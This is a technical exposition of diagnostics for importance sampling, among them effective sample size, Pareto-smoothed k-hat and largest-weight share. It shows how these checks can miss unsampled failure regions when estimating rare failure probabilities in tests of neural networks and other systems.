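The usual check on a finished importance sample is the effective sample size (ESS), the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, estimate that thousands of publications have used it since Augustine Kong introduced it in 1992. They argue that its derivation involves too many approximations for the result to be reliable.

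### Deriving the formula

The ESS depends only on how much the weights vary relative to their mean. If CV is the standard deviation of the weights in the sample divided by their average, then

ESS = n/(1 + CV²).

An ESS of n/2 therefore means that the standard deviation of the weights equals their mean. Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, give another interpretation. If we draw pairs of samples with replacement, in proportion to their weights, the ESS is the expected number of pairs we draw until one consists of the same sample twice.

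The word "effective" comes from a comparison of variances. Owen gives the simplest version in his slides. Suppose the values Y₁, …, Yₙ are independent with the same variance σ², and the weights are fixed numbers. The weighted average Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ then has variance

σ² · Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)².

If the weights are fixed, a weighted average has the same variance as a plain average of m values, σ²/m, when m is the ESS. But in importance sampling, as Owen points out, the weights are not fixed, because each weight depends on the same draw as the value it multiplies.

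Kong's derivation allows for random weights. Let h(x) be the quantity that the tester wants to average under the nominal distribution p, and let μ be its true average. For a failure probability, h(x) is I(x) and μ is p(A). Write E_p for an average under p and E_q for one under the proposal. An average of n draws from p has variance E_p[(h − μ)²]/n. For large n, the self-normalised estimator, which divides by the total weight, has a variance of about E_p[w·(h − μ)²]/n. The true effective sample size is n times the ratio of the two:

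n · E_p[(h − μ)²] / E_p[w·(h − μ)²].

The tester cannot compute this, because it involves the unknown μ and two further averages that are as hard to estimate. Kong's formula follows from assuming that w and (h − μ)² are uncorrelated under p. The denominator then splits into E_p[w] · E_p[(h − μ)²], and the second factor cancels. Since E_p[w] = E_q[w²] = 1 + Var_q(w), what remains is

n/(1 + Var_q(w)).

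Estimating the variance from the sample gives the usual ESS. This ESS does not depend on the function h, so the same sample has the same ESS whether the tester is estimating the average brightness of an image or the probability of a crash.

For rare failures, the assumption is badly wrong. The term (h − μ)² is close to 1 for a failure and close to 0 for any other input. A good proposal gives failures small weights and ordinary inputs large ones, so the term and the weights are strongly correlated when importance sampling works well. Kong and two co-authors acknowledged in 1994 that nothing guarantees the dropped term is small.

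Elvira and colleagues list further approximations in the derivation. It ignores the bias of the self-normalised estimator, which can be significant in small samples. It also assumes that all draws come from one proposal, although researchers often apply the formula to adaptive methods that use many.

### How far the formula can be from the truth

Elvira and colleagues test the formula by estimating the mean of a standard normal distribution with 4, 16 or 256 draws from N(m,1), varying m from 0 to 3. The formula overstates the true effective sample size in every case, and the gap grows with m. For large samples, the expressions above give ESS/n = e^(−m²) for the formula and e^(−m²)/(1 + m²) for the true ratio, so the formula is too high by a factor of 1 + m².

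If the proposal instead has the right mean but is too wide, the formula can give too low a value. The table lists the large-sample values for both kinds of error.

| Proposal | ESS/n by the formula | True ESS/n |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 0.018 | 0.0037 |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 0.00012 | 0.000012 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1.5 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
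| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

In the last two rows, a draw from the proposal is more useful for estimating the mean than a draw from the nominal distribution, because values far from zero affect it most and the wide proposal produces more of them. The formula cannot show this because its value never exceeds n. Elvira and colleagues take the result as evidence against the common belief that a low ESS always means the method is failing.

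The ESS formula cannot give a value below 1, even when the estimator has infinite variance and its true effective sample size is zero. It also does not depend on where the samples are. Particle filters regularly *resample*: they redraw the sample in proportion to the weights, then give every copy equal weight. The ESS is then always n, even if the new sample consists of n copies of a single point.

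The rare-event example is closest to the problem of testing a neural network. The nominal distribution and the proposal are both N(0,1), and the goal is to estimate the probability that |x| exceeds some threshold. This is plain Monte Carlo, so every weight is 1 and the ESS equals the sample size n at any threshold. But the relative standard error of the estimate grows without limit as the threshold rises.

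### All weights or only the failures

Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by |h(x)| before computing the ESS. For a failure probability, this gives the ESS of the failure-restricted weights, which are zero for draws that did not fail. It can be very different from the ESS over all the weights, and researchers often don't state which one they report. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) estimates the probability of large financial losses but computes the ESS over all the weights, including those of draws with no such loss.

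The two-tail example, where the system fails at 4 or above and at −3.6 or below, shows the difference. The proposal is N(4,1), with 10,000 draws. The logarithm of the weight, 8 − 4x, is normal with mean −8 and standard deviation 4. Over all the weights, therefore,

E_q[w] = 1 and E_q[w²] = e^16, or 8.9 million.

ESS/n tends to e^(−16) as n grows, which would give an ESS of 0.001 for 10,000 draws. The ESS of a real sample cannot be below 1, and in a typical run it is about 10, with roughly a quarter of the total weight on one draw. The largest weights belong to draws near 0, far from any failure.

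For the failure-restricted weights, only the failures count, and practically every run contains failures only from the upper region. With T(t) again the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, their sum is about 10,000 · T(4) = 0.317. The sum of their squares is about 10,000 · e^16 · T(8) = 0.0000553. The ESS is therefore

0.317² / 0.0000553, or about 1,800.

This ESS is healthy even though the estimate leaves out five sixths of the failure probability. If the tester could average over enough runs to include the lower region, the same ratio would give an ESS of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

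The next table adds plain Monte Carlo and the mixture that covers both regions.

| Proposal, 10,000 draws | ESS, all weights | ESS, failure-restricted weights | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1), plain Monte Carlo | 10,000 | about 2 | relative standard error 72% |
| N(4,1) | about 10 | about 1,800 | usually 83% too low |
| Equal mixture of N(4,1) and N(−3.6,1) | about 25 | about 1,360 | relative standard error 2.5% |

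The mixture is by far the best proposal, but it doesn't have the highest ESS by either measure. Plain Monte Carlo has the highest ESS over all the weights because it samples from the original distribution. N(4,1) has the highest ESS over the failure-restricted weights because it fits only one failure region, which is easier than fitting two.

The ESS over all weights still matters for the self-normalised estimator, which divides by the total weight. With N(4,1), a handful of draws determine that total, so the self-normalised estimate would be poor even if the lower region did not exist. The ordinary estimator avoids this problem because it divides by n. If the system failed only at 4 or above, the ordinary estimate from 10,000 draws from N(4,1) would be as precise as one from 70 million plain Monte Carlo draws, even though the ESS over all weights would still be about 10.

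For the ordinary estimator, the failure-restricted ESS contains the same information as the standard error computed from the sample:

relative standard error = √(1/ESS − 1/n).

In the example, this gives √(1/1,815 − 1/10,000) = 2.1%, the same figure a tester would calculate directly. Reporting both this figure and the effective sample size therefore provides only one check.

### Constant weights on one of two peaks

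The weights can all be equal even when the samples miss a region. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) describes a target distribution with two peaks, one centred at 0 with 80% of the probability and one at 3 with 20%. The paper evaluates *variational inference*, which fits a simple distribution to a complicated one. A single Gaussian fitted this way covers only one of the peaks.

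Suppose the target has two peaks that don't overlap, one with 80% of the probability and the other with 20%, and the proposal matches one peak exactly. Every weight is 0.8 if the proposal matches the larger peak and 0.2 if it matches the smaller one. Because the weights are equal in each case, the ESS is n, even though the first proposal misses 20% of the probability and the second misses 80%. If the target is a failure distribution, the failure-restricted weights are all 0.8·p(A) or all 0.2·p(A), where p(A) is the failure probability. The estimate of p(A) is then too low by the missing share, but its computed standard error is zero.

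The tester cannot tell a constant weight of 0.2·p(A) from the constant weight p(A) that the ideal proposal would give, because p(A) is unknown. As in the two-tail example, no diagnostic calculated from the sampled weights can detect a region that no draw has reached. Yao and colleagues call such diagnostics *local*. Martino and Elvira add that weights can be nearly equal when all the samples lie close together or in a flat tail of the target.

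The match need not be exact. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, proves a lower bound on the ESS that does not involve the missing share. If the log ratio between the proposal and the covered part of the target is never larger than δ in either direction, then, in the large-sample limit,

ESS/n ≥ e^(−4δ).

With δ = 0.1, a mismatch of about 10%, the ESS is at least 67% of n even if the proposal misses 99.9% of the target.

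Xu also measured this on *neural samplers*, networks trained to sample from a distribution whose density is known only up to a constant. The target had eight peaks in 16 dimensions. A hand-built sampler that reproduced one peak missed 87% of the probability, yet its ESS was between 98% and 99.6% of n. Trained networks that reached two peaks missed 78% to 87%, with an ESS between 91% and 97%. A badly trained sampler that spreads its draws over improbable areas gets a much lower ESS, so the ESS can reveal that failure but not the missed peaks.

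The ESS falls when the proposal reaches every region but in the wrong proportions. On a target with 32 regions, Xu built a sampler that visited them all equally often, which misallocated 64% of the probability and gave an ESS of 14% of n. By contrast, a sampler for the eight-peak target that dropped the two lightest peaks and kept the right proportions among the rest missed 10% of the probability but had an ESS of 100% of n.

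The average weight contains information that the ESS discards. Xu proves that if the sampler misses a share M of the target, the average weight is (1 − M) times the target's normalising constant, so a tester who knows the true constant can calculate M. For failure-restricted weights, however, that constant is p(A), the probability the tester is trying to estimate. The average of all the weights should be 1, but missing a failure region hardly changes it. In the two-tail example, the average would be 0.99984 if the proposal could never produce the lower region.

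### Before the first large weight

In the two-tail example, a single draw from the lower region would reduce the ESS to 1, but almost no run contains one. Until one appears, the failure-restricted ESS grows in proportion to the number of draws, from 1,800 at 10,000 draws to 180,000 at a million, as it would for a sound proposal.

The ESS can also be too high within a region that the sample has reached. In the example with 784 irrelevant camera noise values, every draw is a failure, so the two versions of the ESS are the same. Half of the average squared weight comes from draws that occur about once in 90 million. Shorter runs contain none of these draws, so their ESS is too high.

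| Draws | Typical ESS | Share of n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 55 | 0.6% |
| Large-sample limit | – | 0.04% |

With 10,000 draws, an ESS of 55 implies a relative standard error of 13%, but the true one is 50%. ESS/n falls as the sample grows, which a tester can detect by computing it on the first tenth of the sample and on the whole. A marked drop suggests that larger weights are still to come. This comparison would give no warning in the two-tail example, where ESS/n stays at 18%.

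### Other effective numbers

For weights whose variance is infinite, Sanz-Alonso suggests a version based on the KL divergence. Let w̄ᵢ be each weight divided by the total. The divergence of these normalised weights from n equal ones is Σ w̄ᵢ·ln(n·w̄ᵢ), and the *KL-based ESS* is

n / exp( Σ w̄ᵢ·ln(n·w̄ᵢ) ).

The KL-based ESS also lies between 1 and n. For the one-dimensional proposal whose standard deviation is 30% too small, the ordinary ESS/n tends to zero, but the KL-based version tends to 85%, which better reflects how accurate short runs usually are. It also settles sooner. In the camera example, it tends to about 200 per 10,000 draws and depends mainly on draws that occur about once in 400, which a sample of 10,000 contains. However, it is a less reliable guide to the variance. An ESS of 200 would suggest a relative standard error of 7%, while the true value is 50%.

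Martino and Elvira show that the KL-based version, which other authors call *perplexity*, belongs to a family that also includes the usual formula:

( Σ w̄ᵢ^β )^(1/(1−β)).

Here β controls how heavily the largest weights count, and a higher β never gives a larger result. Setting β = 2 gives the usual ESS, and letting β approach 1 gives the KL-based one. At β = 0, the formula counts the nonzero weights, and as β grows without limit it approaches 1 divided by the largest normalised weight. For the failure-restricted weights in the two-tail example, these are the values with 10,000 draws from N(4,1):

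| β | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of failures | about 5,000 |
| 1 | KL-based ESS | about 2,330 |
| 2 | Usual ESS | about 1,800 |
| ∞ | 1/largest normalised weight | about 940 |

Every member of the family is a function of the weights alone, so none of them gives any sign of the lower region.

The *effective number of proposals* also uses the positions of the samples. Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, introduced it in August 2026 for methods that run several proposals side by side. Such proposals may all drift to the same place while the weights stay even. Let vⱼ be the share of the total weight on draws from proposal j, and let ρⱼ measure its overlap with the others. To find ρⱼ, the tester takes each draw from proposal j, adds up the weight of all the samples near it, and divides by the part that comes from proposal j itself. The weighted average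 of these ratios, capped at 1/vⱼ, is ρⱼ. The effective number is then

1 / Σ vⱼ²·ρⱼ.

Five equally weighted proposals in five different places have vⱼ = 1/5 and ρⱼ = 1, so the effective number of proposals is 5. If all five are in the same place, ρⱼ = 5 and the effective number is 1. Mousavi and Elvira confirmed this on a two-dimensional target with five peaks. The effective number was 5.0 with one proposal on each peak and 1.0 with all five on one peak, while the ESS fell only from 79% to 73% of the sample size.

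They also used the measure to decide when to move some of the proposals during adaptation. Over 40 rounds with 50 proposals that all started together, the unmodified method found 3.6 of the five peaks on average. Moving proposals whenever the ESS fell below half the sample size raised this to 4.75 but took 22 interventions. Moving them based on the effective number of proposals raised it to 4.9 with about one intervention. In both cases, the additional peaks were found by moving proposals to new positions, some of which were random points from the whole search area.

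The effective number of proposals also cannot reveal a missed region, because it uses only samples already drawn. If the target had a sixth peak that no proposal had reached, five well-separated proposals would still score 5. A low score does not always indicate a problem, since several proposals on the only failure region would also score 1. In high dimensions, the score can be too high. The measure counts two samples as near if their distance is small compared with a bandwidth, which Mousavi and Elvira set close to the proposal's standard deviation. In 784 dimensions, two draws from the same standard normal distribution are about 40 units apart. With a bandwidth of 1, no sample would have any neighbours, every ρⱼ would be 1, and five identical proposals would score 5. To avoid this, the bandwidth would have to grow roughly as the square root of the dimension.

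One variant of the ESS avoids this problem because it draws samples from the target instead of the proposal. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) calls this *forward estimation* and recommends it for detecting missed peaks, and *SE(3) Equivariant Augmented Coupling Flows* (2023) reports both kinds of ESS for its models. The forward version divides n by the average of r(x), the ratio of the target density to the proposal density, over draws from the target. When the target is the failure distribution, the failures in a plain Monte Carlo run are draws from it. In the two-tail example, it takes about 5,200 plain Monte Carlo draws on average to get one failure. That failure has an 83% chance of lying in the lower region, where r is above 10¹³, so it would probably reveal the missed region. When failures are very rare, however, getting even one takes a very large number of draws.

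### What low and high values justify

Elvira and Martino describe a low ESS as a symptom of malfunction, but say that a high ESS does not guarantee good behaviour. For rare failures, what a low ESS implies depends on which weights it is computed from. A low ESS over all the weights is a reason to avoid using the self-normalised estimator or reusing the sample for other averages, but it is not evidence against the ordinary estimate of the failure probability.

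An estimate can be accurate even when the ESS is only a few percent of the sample size. Owen estimates the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. His first proposal made every task four times longer on average. He discarded it because the ESS was 4.9 out of 10,000, with 43% of the weight on one draw. He then lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date and made 200,000 draws. The ESS was 7,470, under 4% of the sample, but the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with plain Monte Carlo. The estimate was 0.000032, with a relative standard error of 1.1%.

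A low ESS over the failure-restricted weights always means an imprecise estimate. The computed relative standard error is about 10% at an ESS of 100 and about 50% at an ESS of 4. The true error may well be larger, because the sample may not yet contain the largest weights. The remedy depends on how many draws failed. If the ESS is 2 because only two draws failed, the proposal rarely produces failures, as in plain Monte Carlo. If it is 2 even though 5,000 draws failed, the weights are degenerate and the tester needs a better proposal.

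A high failure-restricted ESS means only that no small group of draws dominates the estimate. If ESS/n has also stayed steady as the sample grew, a high ESS supports a small error bar for the probability of the failures that the sample represents. Even an ESS equal to n is not evidence that the sample represents all the failures.

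## Sample variance, largest weights and tail estimates as checks

The standard error of an importance sampling estimate comes from the same draws as the estimate. If those draws miss a failure region or a rare large weight, neither the estimate nor its standard error will reflect it.

### The variance computed from the sample

A common stopping rule is to keep drawing until the variance computed from the sample falls below a tolerance ε. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this rule is unsound in general. Let r(x) be the ratio of the target density to the proposal density, and let f be the function whose average under the target the tester wants, scaled so that the average of f² is at most 1. The computed variance of the estimate from n draws is

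v = (1/n²) · Σ (f(xᵢ)·r(xᵢ))² − (estimate)²/n.

The theorem covers every target, every proposal and every such f. In each case there is a sample size no larger than

2^(1 + 1/ε³) / ε²

at which v is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This limit depends only on the tolerance. The number of draws that an accurate estimate needs has no limit, because the proposal can be arbitrarily far from the target, so for a hard enough problem the rule will probably stop too early. For ε = 0.1 the limit is about 2 × 10³⁰³, so the theorem is an objection in principle, and Chatterjee and Diaconis do not know whether a more realistic limit is possible.

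This is because v depends mainly on ratios within a limited factor of n. Draws with a ratio of at most a add no more than a/n to v on average, so ratios far below n have little effect. Ratios far above n are rare, because the proposal produces a ratio above b with probability at most 1/b, and a run of n draws therefore contains one with probability at most n/b. So v has an appreciable chance of being large only if the target gives appreciable probability to inputs whose ratio is within a limited factor of n. The target's total probability is 1, so this can be true of only a few widely spaced values of n. A tester who tries enough sample sizes, each many times the last, must come to one where v is probably small, and the number of sizes needed depends only on ε.

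At realistic sample sizes, the computed standard error can be small even when the estimate is far from the correct value. Suppose the proposal is 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. With f equal to 1 everywhere, the correct answer is exactly 1, but a typical estimate from 100 draws is around 0.08, with a computed standard error of about 0.05. In a simulation by Chatterjee and Diaconis, the computed standard deviation stayed fairly small from one draw to a million.

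A tester of rare failures would divide that standard error by the estimate, and the resulting 60% would be a clear warning. Chatterjee and Diaconis have no proof that such rescaled versions fail in the same way. Choi and Glynn explain that the relative version can mislead because the inputs that contribute most to the average weight are often different from those that contribute most to the average squared weight. A sample that has reached the first kind but not the second has a temporarily small relative variance. The relative variance is also temporarily small when a sample misses the most probable failures. In the two-tail example, the system fails at 4 or above and at −3.6 or below, and the proposal is N(4,1). A rule that stops at a relative standard error of 10% would stop after about 450 draws, with an estimate 83% too low.

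Chatterjee and Diaconis point out that earlier results in favour of the variance test show only that the computed variance v is small once the estimate is accurate. A tester can therefore reject an estimate when v is large, but a small v is not enough to accept it.

### The share of the largest weight

An estimate of the KL divergence might look like a better test, since the divergence determines the required sample size. Chatterjee and Diaconis expect it to have the same fault, because it would itself be an importance sampling estimate. They propose a quantity that is not one, the largest ratio as a share of the total:

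max r(xᵢ) / Σ r(xᵢ).

One check is to repeat the whole simulation many times, average the largest weight's share of the total weight, and accept a sample size when the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. An unknown constant factor in the weights cancels when computing the share. The share always lies between 0 and 1, so a moderate number of repetitions estimates its average well.

Chatterjee and Diaconis's argument for the test starts from a sample whose size n is much smaller than the exponential of the KL divergence. Let a be the largest ratio in the sample. The other ratios add up on average to about n times the target probability of the inputs with ratios below a. Because n is too small, these inputs are in the lower tail of the log-ratio's distribution under the target, and most of that tail's probability is usually close to its upper end, log a. The sum then comes mainly from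 a few ratios of about the same size as a, so the largest one makes up a substantial share of it. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove this only for certain models from statistical physics. They also prove a general converse, that the average share must be small once the estimate is accurate, but their bound is too weak for practical use.

In the coin example, with 500 repetitions at each sample size, the average share was stable and correctly indicated that small samples had not converged. In the same test on Donald Knuth's method for counting paths that never cross themselves on a 10 × 10 grid, the share was above 0.2 with 1,000 draws, began to get small around 10,000 and was tiny at 100,000.

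The drawback is that the repetitions require extra computation. The share from a single run is a poor substitute because it varies a great deal even in large samples, as Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) note in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*. A threshold of 0.01 can also be strict. In the camera example, where the proposal shifts 784 irrelevant noise values by 0.1 each, the largest weight is typically about 10% of the total weight in 10,000 draws, which justifies a warning. The share falls to 1% only after about two million draws, when the relative standard error is already 3.6%.

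In the two-tail example, the failure-restricted weights in a run of 10,000 draws add up to about 0.317. The largest is about 0.000335, or about 0.1% of the total, which is a tenth of the suggested threshold. Repeating the simulation would not help, because practically no run contains a draw from the lower region.

The largest share, like the ESS, depends on which weights the tester includes. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* records it over all the weights. In the two-tail example this share is about a quarter, but it would be the same if the system failed only at 4 or above, so it is not evidence of the missing region.

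Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample of their own. The proposal draws a whole number from 1 to N with equal probability, and the target gives slightly more than half of its probability to N and spreads the rest evenly over the other numbers. The target-to-proposal ratio is ½ everywhere except at N, where it is (N+1)/2. If N is a million, about 99.9% of runs with 1,000 draws never produce N. In those runs, each draw has exactly 0.1% of the total weight, and the estimate of the target's total probability is 0.5 instead of 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis still expect the test to work in many natural problems. This is optimistic for rare failures, because a failure set with a separate, unsampled region has the same structure as the counterexample.

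### Fitting a curve to the largest weights

*Pareto-smoothed importance sampling* (PSIS) uses several hundred of the largest weights instead of one. Vehtari and colleagues take the largest 20% of the n weights, or the largest 3√n if that is fewer, which makes 300 weights for 10,000 draws. Let u be the cut-off above which these weights lie. They fit a *generalised Pareto distribution*, under which the fraction of these weights that exceed u + y is

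(1 + k·y/σ)^(−1/k).

The scale σ describes how far the weights spread above the cut-off, and the shape k describes how slowly the tail falls off. The fitted value of k is *k-hat*. If k is positive, the average of a power of the weight is finite only for powers below 1/k, so the variance is finite when k is below 0.5 and the mean when k is below 1. The tail is exponential if k is zero, and the weights have an upper limit if k is negative.

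The method then replaces the largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted curve, capped at the largest original weight. This makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias. Vehtari and colleagues develop the method for the self-normalised estimator but state that the smoothing and k-hat also apply to the ordinary one.

The two usual thresholds, 0.5 and 0.7, follow from the meaning of k. Below 0.5, the variance is finite and the error shrinks at the normal rate of 1/√n. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the smoothed estimate is still useful but converges more slowly. At 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many draws, rather than four times as many. Above 0.7, bias dominates the error and the computed standard error becomes unreliable. The 0.7 limit applies only to smoothed weights. At k = 0.7, the 99th percentile of the error across runs is roughly ten times larger for raw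 weights than for smoothed ones, according to the approximations in Vehtari and colleagues.

An earlier version of the method, by Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017), also titled *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, warned the user whenever k-hat exceeded 0.7. The published version makes the limit depend on the sample size. Its rule of thumb for the number of draws that a reliable smoothed estimate requires is

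10^(1/(1−k)).

This is 100 draws at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7, 100,000 at 0.8 and ten billion at 0.9. Solving for k gives the largest acceptable value for a given n, which the paper caps at 0.7 because of the bias:

k-hat < min(1 − 1/log₁₀ n, 0.7).

The limit is therefore 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 from about 2,000 upwards. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), a comparison of approximate methods for Bayesian regression, lists both the fixed limit and the limit that depends on sample size as thresholds used in practice.

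k-hat describes the tail as far as the sample has reached, which makes it useful in high dimension. Vehtari and colleagues take 10,000 draws from a heavy-tailed proposal, a Student-t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, for a standard normal target. The weights have an upper limit in any number of dimensions, so the true k is negative and the variance is finite. With 128 dimensions, however, only a few draws have any appreciable weight, and k-hat is above 0.7. With 1,024 dimensions the upper limit is about 2 × 10⁷⁷, far beyond anything a sample could contain, and the weights behave as if there were no limit.

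Similarly, the weights in the camera example have finite variance and a true k of zero, but k-hat is about 0.9 with 10,000 draws. This warning is correct, whereas the standard error computed from the sample is far too small. With a million draws, k-hat is still about 0.75 although the relative standard error has fallen to 5%, so a k-hat somewhat above 0.7 does not prove that an estimate is useless. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* also cautions that an approximation with a large k-hat may still be useful.

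For a failure probability, the tester should fit the curve to the failure-restricted weights. The 2017 version instead multiplies each weight by √(1 + f²) when the function f can equal zero. If f is 1 for failures and 0 otherwise, this multiplies the weights of failures by 1.41 and leaves the others unchanged, so harmless draws with large weights can still dominate the fit. With N(4,1) in the two-tail example, k-hat would then be around 1.3 even if the lower region did not exist. Fitting only the failures requires enough of them to make up the tail. A plain Monte Carlo run with two failures in 10,000 draws has 298 zeros among its 300 largest failure-restricted weights.

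In the two-tail example, the failure-restricted weights in a typical run cannot exceed e^(−8), and many lie close to that limit. The fitted k is therefore negative, which is the best possible result. Even the exact tail, with the lower region included, has k = 0, because the weights there are large but their tail falls off like that of a lognormal distribution, which has finite variance.

The table compares the three checks on four examples, each with 10,000 draws and failure-restricted weights.

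| Example | Quality of the estimate | Computed relative standard error | Largest share | k-hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 noise values shifted by 0.1 | relative standard error 50% | 13% | about 10% | about 0.9 |
| Failure at 4 or above, N(10,1) | about 30,000 times too low | above 50% | above 50% | above 3 |
| Two tails, N(4,1) | 83% too low | 2.1% | 0.1% | below 0 |
| Two tails, equal mixture of N(4,1) and N(−3.6,1) | relative standard error 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.2% | below 0 |

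The largest weight share and k-hat correctly reject the first two estimates, including the first, whose computed standard error is far too small. No column ranks the last two estimates correctly.

### Do missed modes show in the joint weights?

k-hat is one of the diagnostics that Yao and colleagues call local, and in their example with two separate peaks k is 0. They add that the limitation is often milder in practice. If an approximation misses a mode (a peak of the target) in the distribution of one variable, the joint distribution of all the variables usually fits badly too, and k-hat for the joint weights is then large.

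Their evidence comes from a model that classifies leukaemia samples from 7,129 gene measurements on 72 patients. A simple Gaussian approximation missed one of the two modes of one gene's parameter, and k-hat for the joint distribution was 9.8, far above the threshold. But such an approximation fits a model with thousands of parameters badly in many ways, any of which could have produced that value. The example therefore shows that an approximation that missed a mode also failed the test, but not that the missed mode caused the failure.

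They also prove that k for a single variable is never larger than k for all the variables jointly. This supports their reply only in part, because the proof concerns the exact k, which depends on draws too rare to appear in a run of realistic length. A missed mode affects k-hat only if the proposal also fits badly where it does sample. In rare-event work, a tester adjusts the proposal to fit the failures already found, and the better the fit, the less sign there is of any others.

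Yao and colleagues suggest using the PSIS weights to estimate the KL divergence of the target from the approximation as a further check. In their example with two peaks, this check would not work if the target's normalising constant were unknown, because the equal weights would be rescaled to average 1. Every log ratio would then be zero, and so would the estimated divergence. The normalising constant of a failure distribution is always unknown, because it is the failure probability.

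Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that an artificial target can have a thick tail that looks thin in small samples, and cite Chatterjee and Diaconis's counterexample. They report that they have seen this in their simulations and applications only with very small samples. But their experience is mainly with Bayesian models. Adaptive methods for rare failures miss regions often enough that it happens in standard test problems, such as the one with three failure regions where nearly every run lost the same region.

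Brown (2026), in *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions*, proves a limit on all checks of this type. The result concerns a close relative of importance sampling, which draws each candidate from a fixed proposal and accepts or rejects it by comparing its weight with that of the current sample. Consider two targets whose weights are proportional to each other outside some set B. Suppose that the sampler works well for the second target, and call the difference between the two correct answers Δ. Then for any diagnostic computed from the samples and any δ below Δ, the chance that the diagnostic passes on the first target while the answer is wrong by at least Δ − δ is no less than

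P(pass on the second target) − P(error above δ on the second target) − P(any candidate lands in B).

The proof runs both samplers with the same random numbers. Their output is identical until a candidate lands in B, so until then every diagnostic has the same value for both. This matches the earlier argument for weighted samples in the two-tail example, where B is the lower region and the last term would be 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Brown applies the result to *R-hat*, a popular statistic that compares several independent runs, and shows that it can pass with probability approaching 1 while every run is wrong.

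### The average of all the weights

If both densities are normalised and the proposal can produce everything that the nominal distribution can, the expected value of the weights is exactly 1. Comparing their average with 1 takes almost no extra computation and can reveal a programming error, such as a constant missing from one of the densities. An average clearly above 1 is especially suspicious, because the expected value of correct weights cannot exceed 1.

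An average weight well below 1 usually means that the sample has not covered the nominal distribution. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove, in the second half of their theorem on sample size, that this average is very likely too low when the sample is much smaller than the exponential of the KL divergence of the nominal distribution from the proposal. But a good proposal for rare failures is meant to differ from the nominal distribution, so the average can be low even when the failure estimate is accurate. In the example of the car that fails in fog and glare, the ideal proposal makes the average 0.0011 instead of 1, although the estimate of the failure probability is perfect. With N(4,1) in the two-tail example, the average over 10,000 draws is typically between 0.5 and 0.6, and nearly all of the shortfall comes from harmless inputs around and below 0.

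Missing a failure region changes the average weight by at most the region's nominal probability, which is 0.000159 for the lower region in the two-tail example. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1, reducing the standard error of their average to 0.000159 takes about 40 million draws, and detecting the missed region reliably would take several times more. Plain Monte Carlo produces a failure from that region about once in 6,300 draws. In general, detecting a missed region of probability P through the average weight takes a number of draws proportional to 1/P², while finding it by plain Monte Carlo takes only about 1/P.

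### Logarithmic relative accuracy

Choi and Glynn propose a diagnostic that does take unsampled regions into account, as long as the tester knows where they are. Their setting is again the average of m independent terms, with a sample of n = e^(rm) draws. The *logarithmic relative accuracy* (LRA) is the limit, as m grows, of

−(1/m) · ln |estimate/p(A) − 1|.

An LRA of δ means that the relative error is roughly e^(−δm), so higher is better. For standard normal terms and a proposal that moves the mean of each term to θ, their theorem gives

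LRA(r) = min [ x²/2 + ½·max(0, r − (x−θ)²/2) ] − min x²/2,

with both minima over the averages x that count as failures.

For each failing average x, the sample contains no averages near x until r exceeds (x−θ)²/2, and the error from leaving them out stays constant. After that, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. The smallest value in the formula corresponds to the largest source of error. Choi and Glynn prove that the LRA equals r/2 at every sample size if and only if the relative variance grows more slowly than exponentially with m.

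For their event with two tails, an average above 1 or below −1.2, and a proposal with mean 1, the formula becomes

LRA(r) = min( r/2, 0.22 + ½·max(0, r − 2.42) ).

The second term produces the plateau described earlier. For m = 20, the formula predicts that the error stops shrinking at about 1.2% after 6,600 draws and does not improve again until about 10²¹ draws. The lower tail's exact share of the probability is 1.0%, so the approximation is good even for 20 terms.

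The one-variable example with two tails fits the same framework. It is equivalent to averaging 16 standard normal terms, with failure when the average is at least 1 or at most −0.9, and then multiplying the average by 4. Moving the mean of each term to 1 is the same as using N(4,1). Here the unsampled region is the more probable one. The LRA is zero until r reaches 1.8, which corresponds to several trillion draws, so the relative error does not shrink before then. For an equal mixture of proposals aimed at the two regions, the LRA is r/2 from the start.

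The LRA is calculated from the distributions and the failure set, and Choi and Glynn give no way to estimate it from samples. A tester who knows only about the upper region would put only that region into the formula and get r/2, the best possible result. For a neural network with an unknown failure set, the LRA can therefore show how much harm a suspected region would do and how a proposal compares with plain Monte Carlo at a given budget, but it cannot confirm that a finished run is accurate.

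The table sets out what each check contributes on the two problems, with the failure-restricted effective sample size for comparison.

| Check | Weight degeneracy | Missed failure regions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance computed from the sample | Detected once the sample contains the large weights; understated before that | Not detected |
| Failure-restricted ESS | Same information as the relative standard error | Not detected |
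| Largest share of the failure-restricted weight | Usually detected, even in short runs; noisy unless averaged over repeated runs | Not detected |
| k-hat of the failure-restricted weights | Usually detected if several hundred draws fail; sometimes a warning about a usable estimate | Detected only if the proposal also fits badly where it samples |
| Average of all the weights | Relevant to the self-normalised estimator; can be far from 1 for a good proposal | Effect no larger than the missed mass, and normally hidden by noise |
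| Logarithmic relative accuracy | Predicted in advance when the distributions and the failure set are known | Predicted only for regions the tester already knows about |

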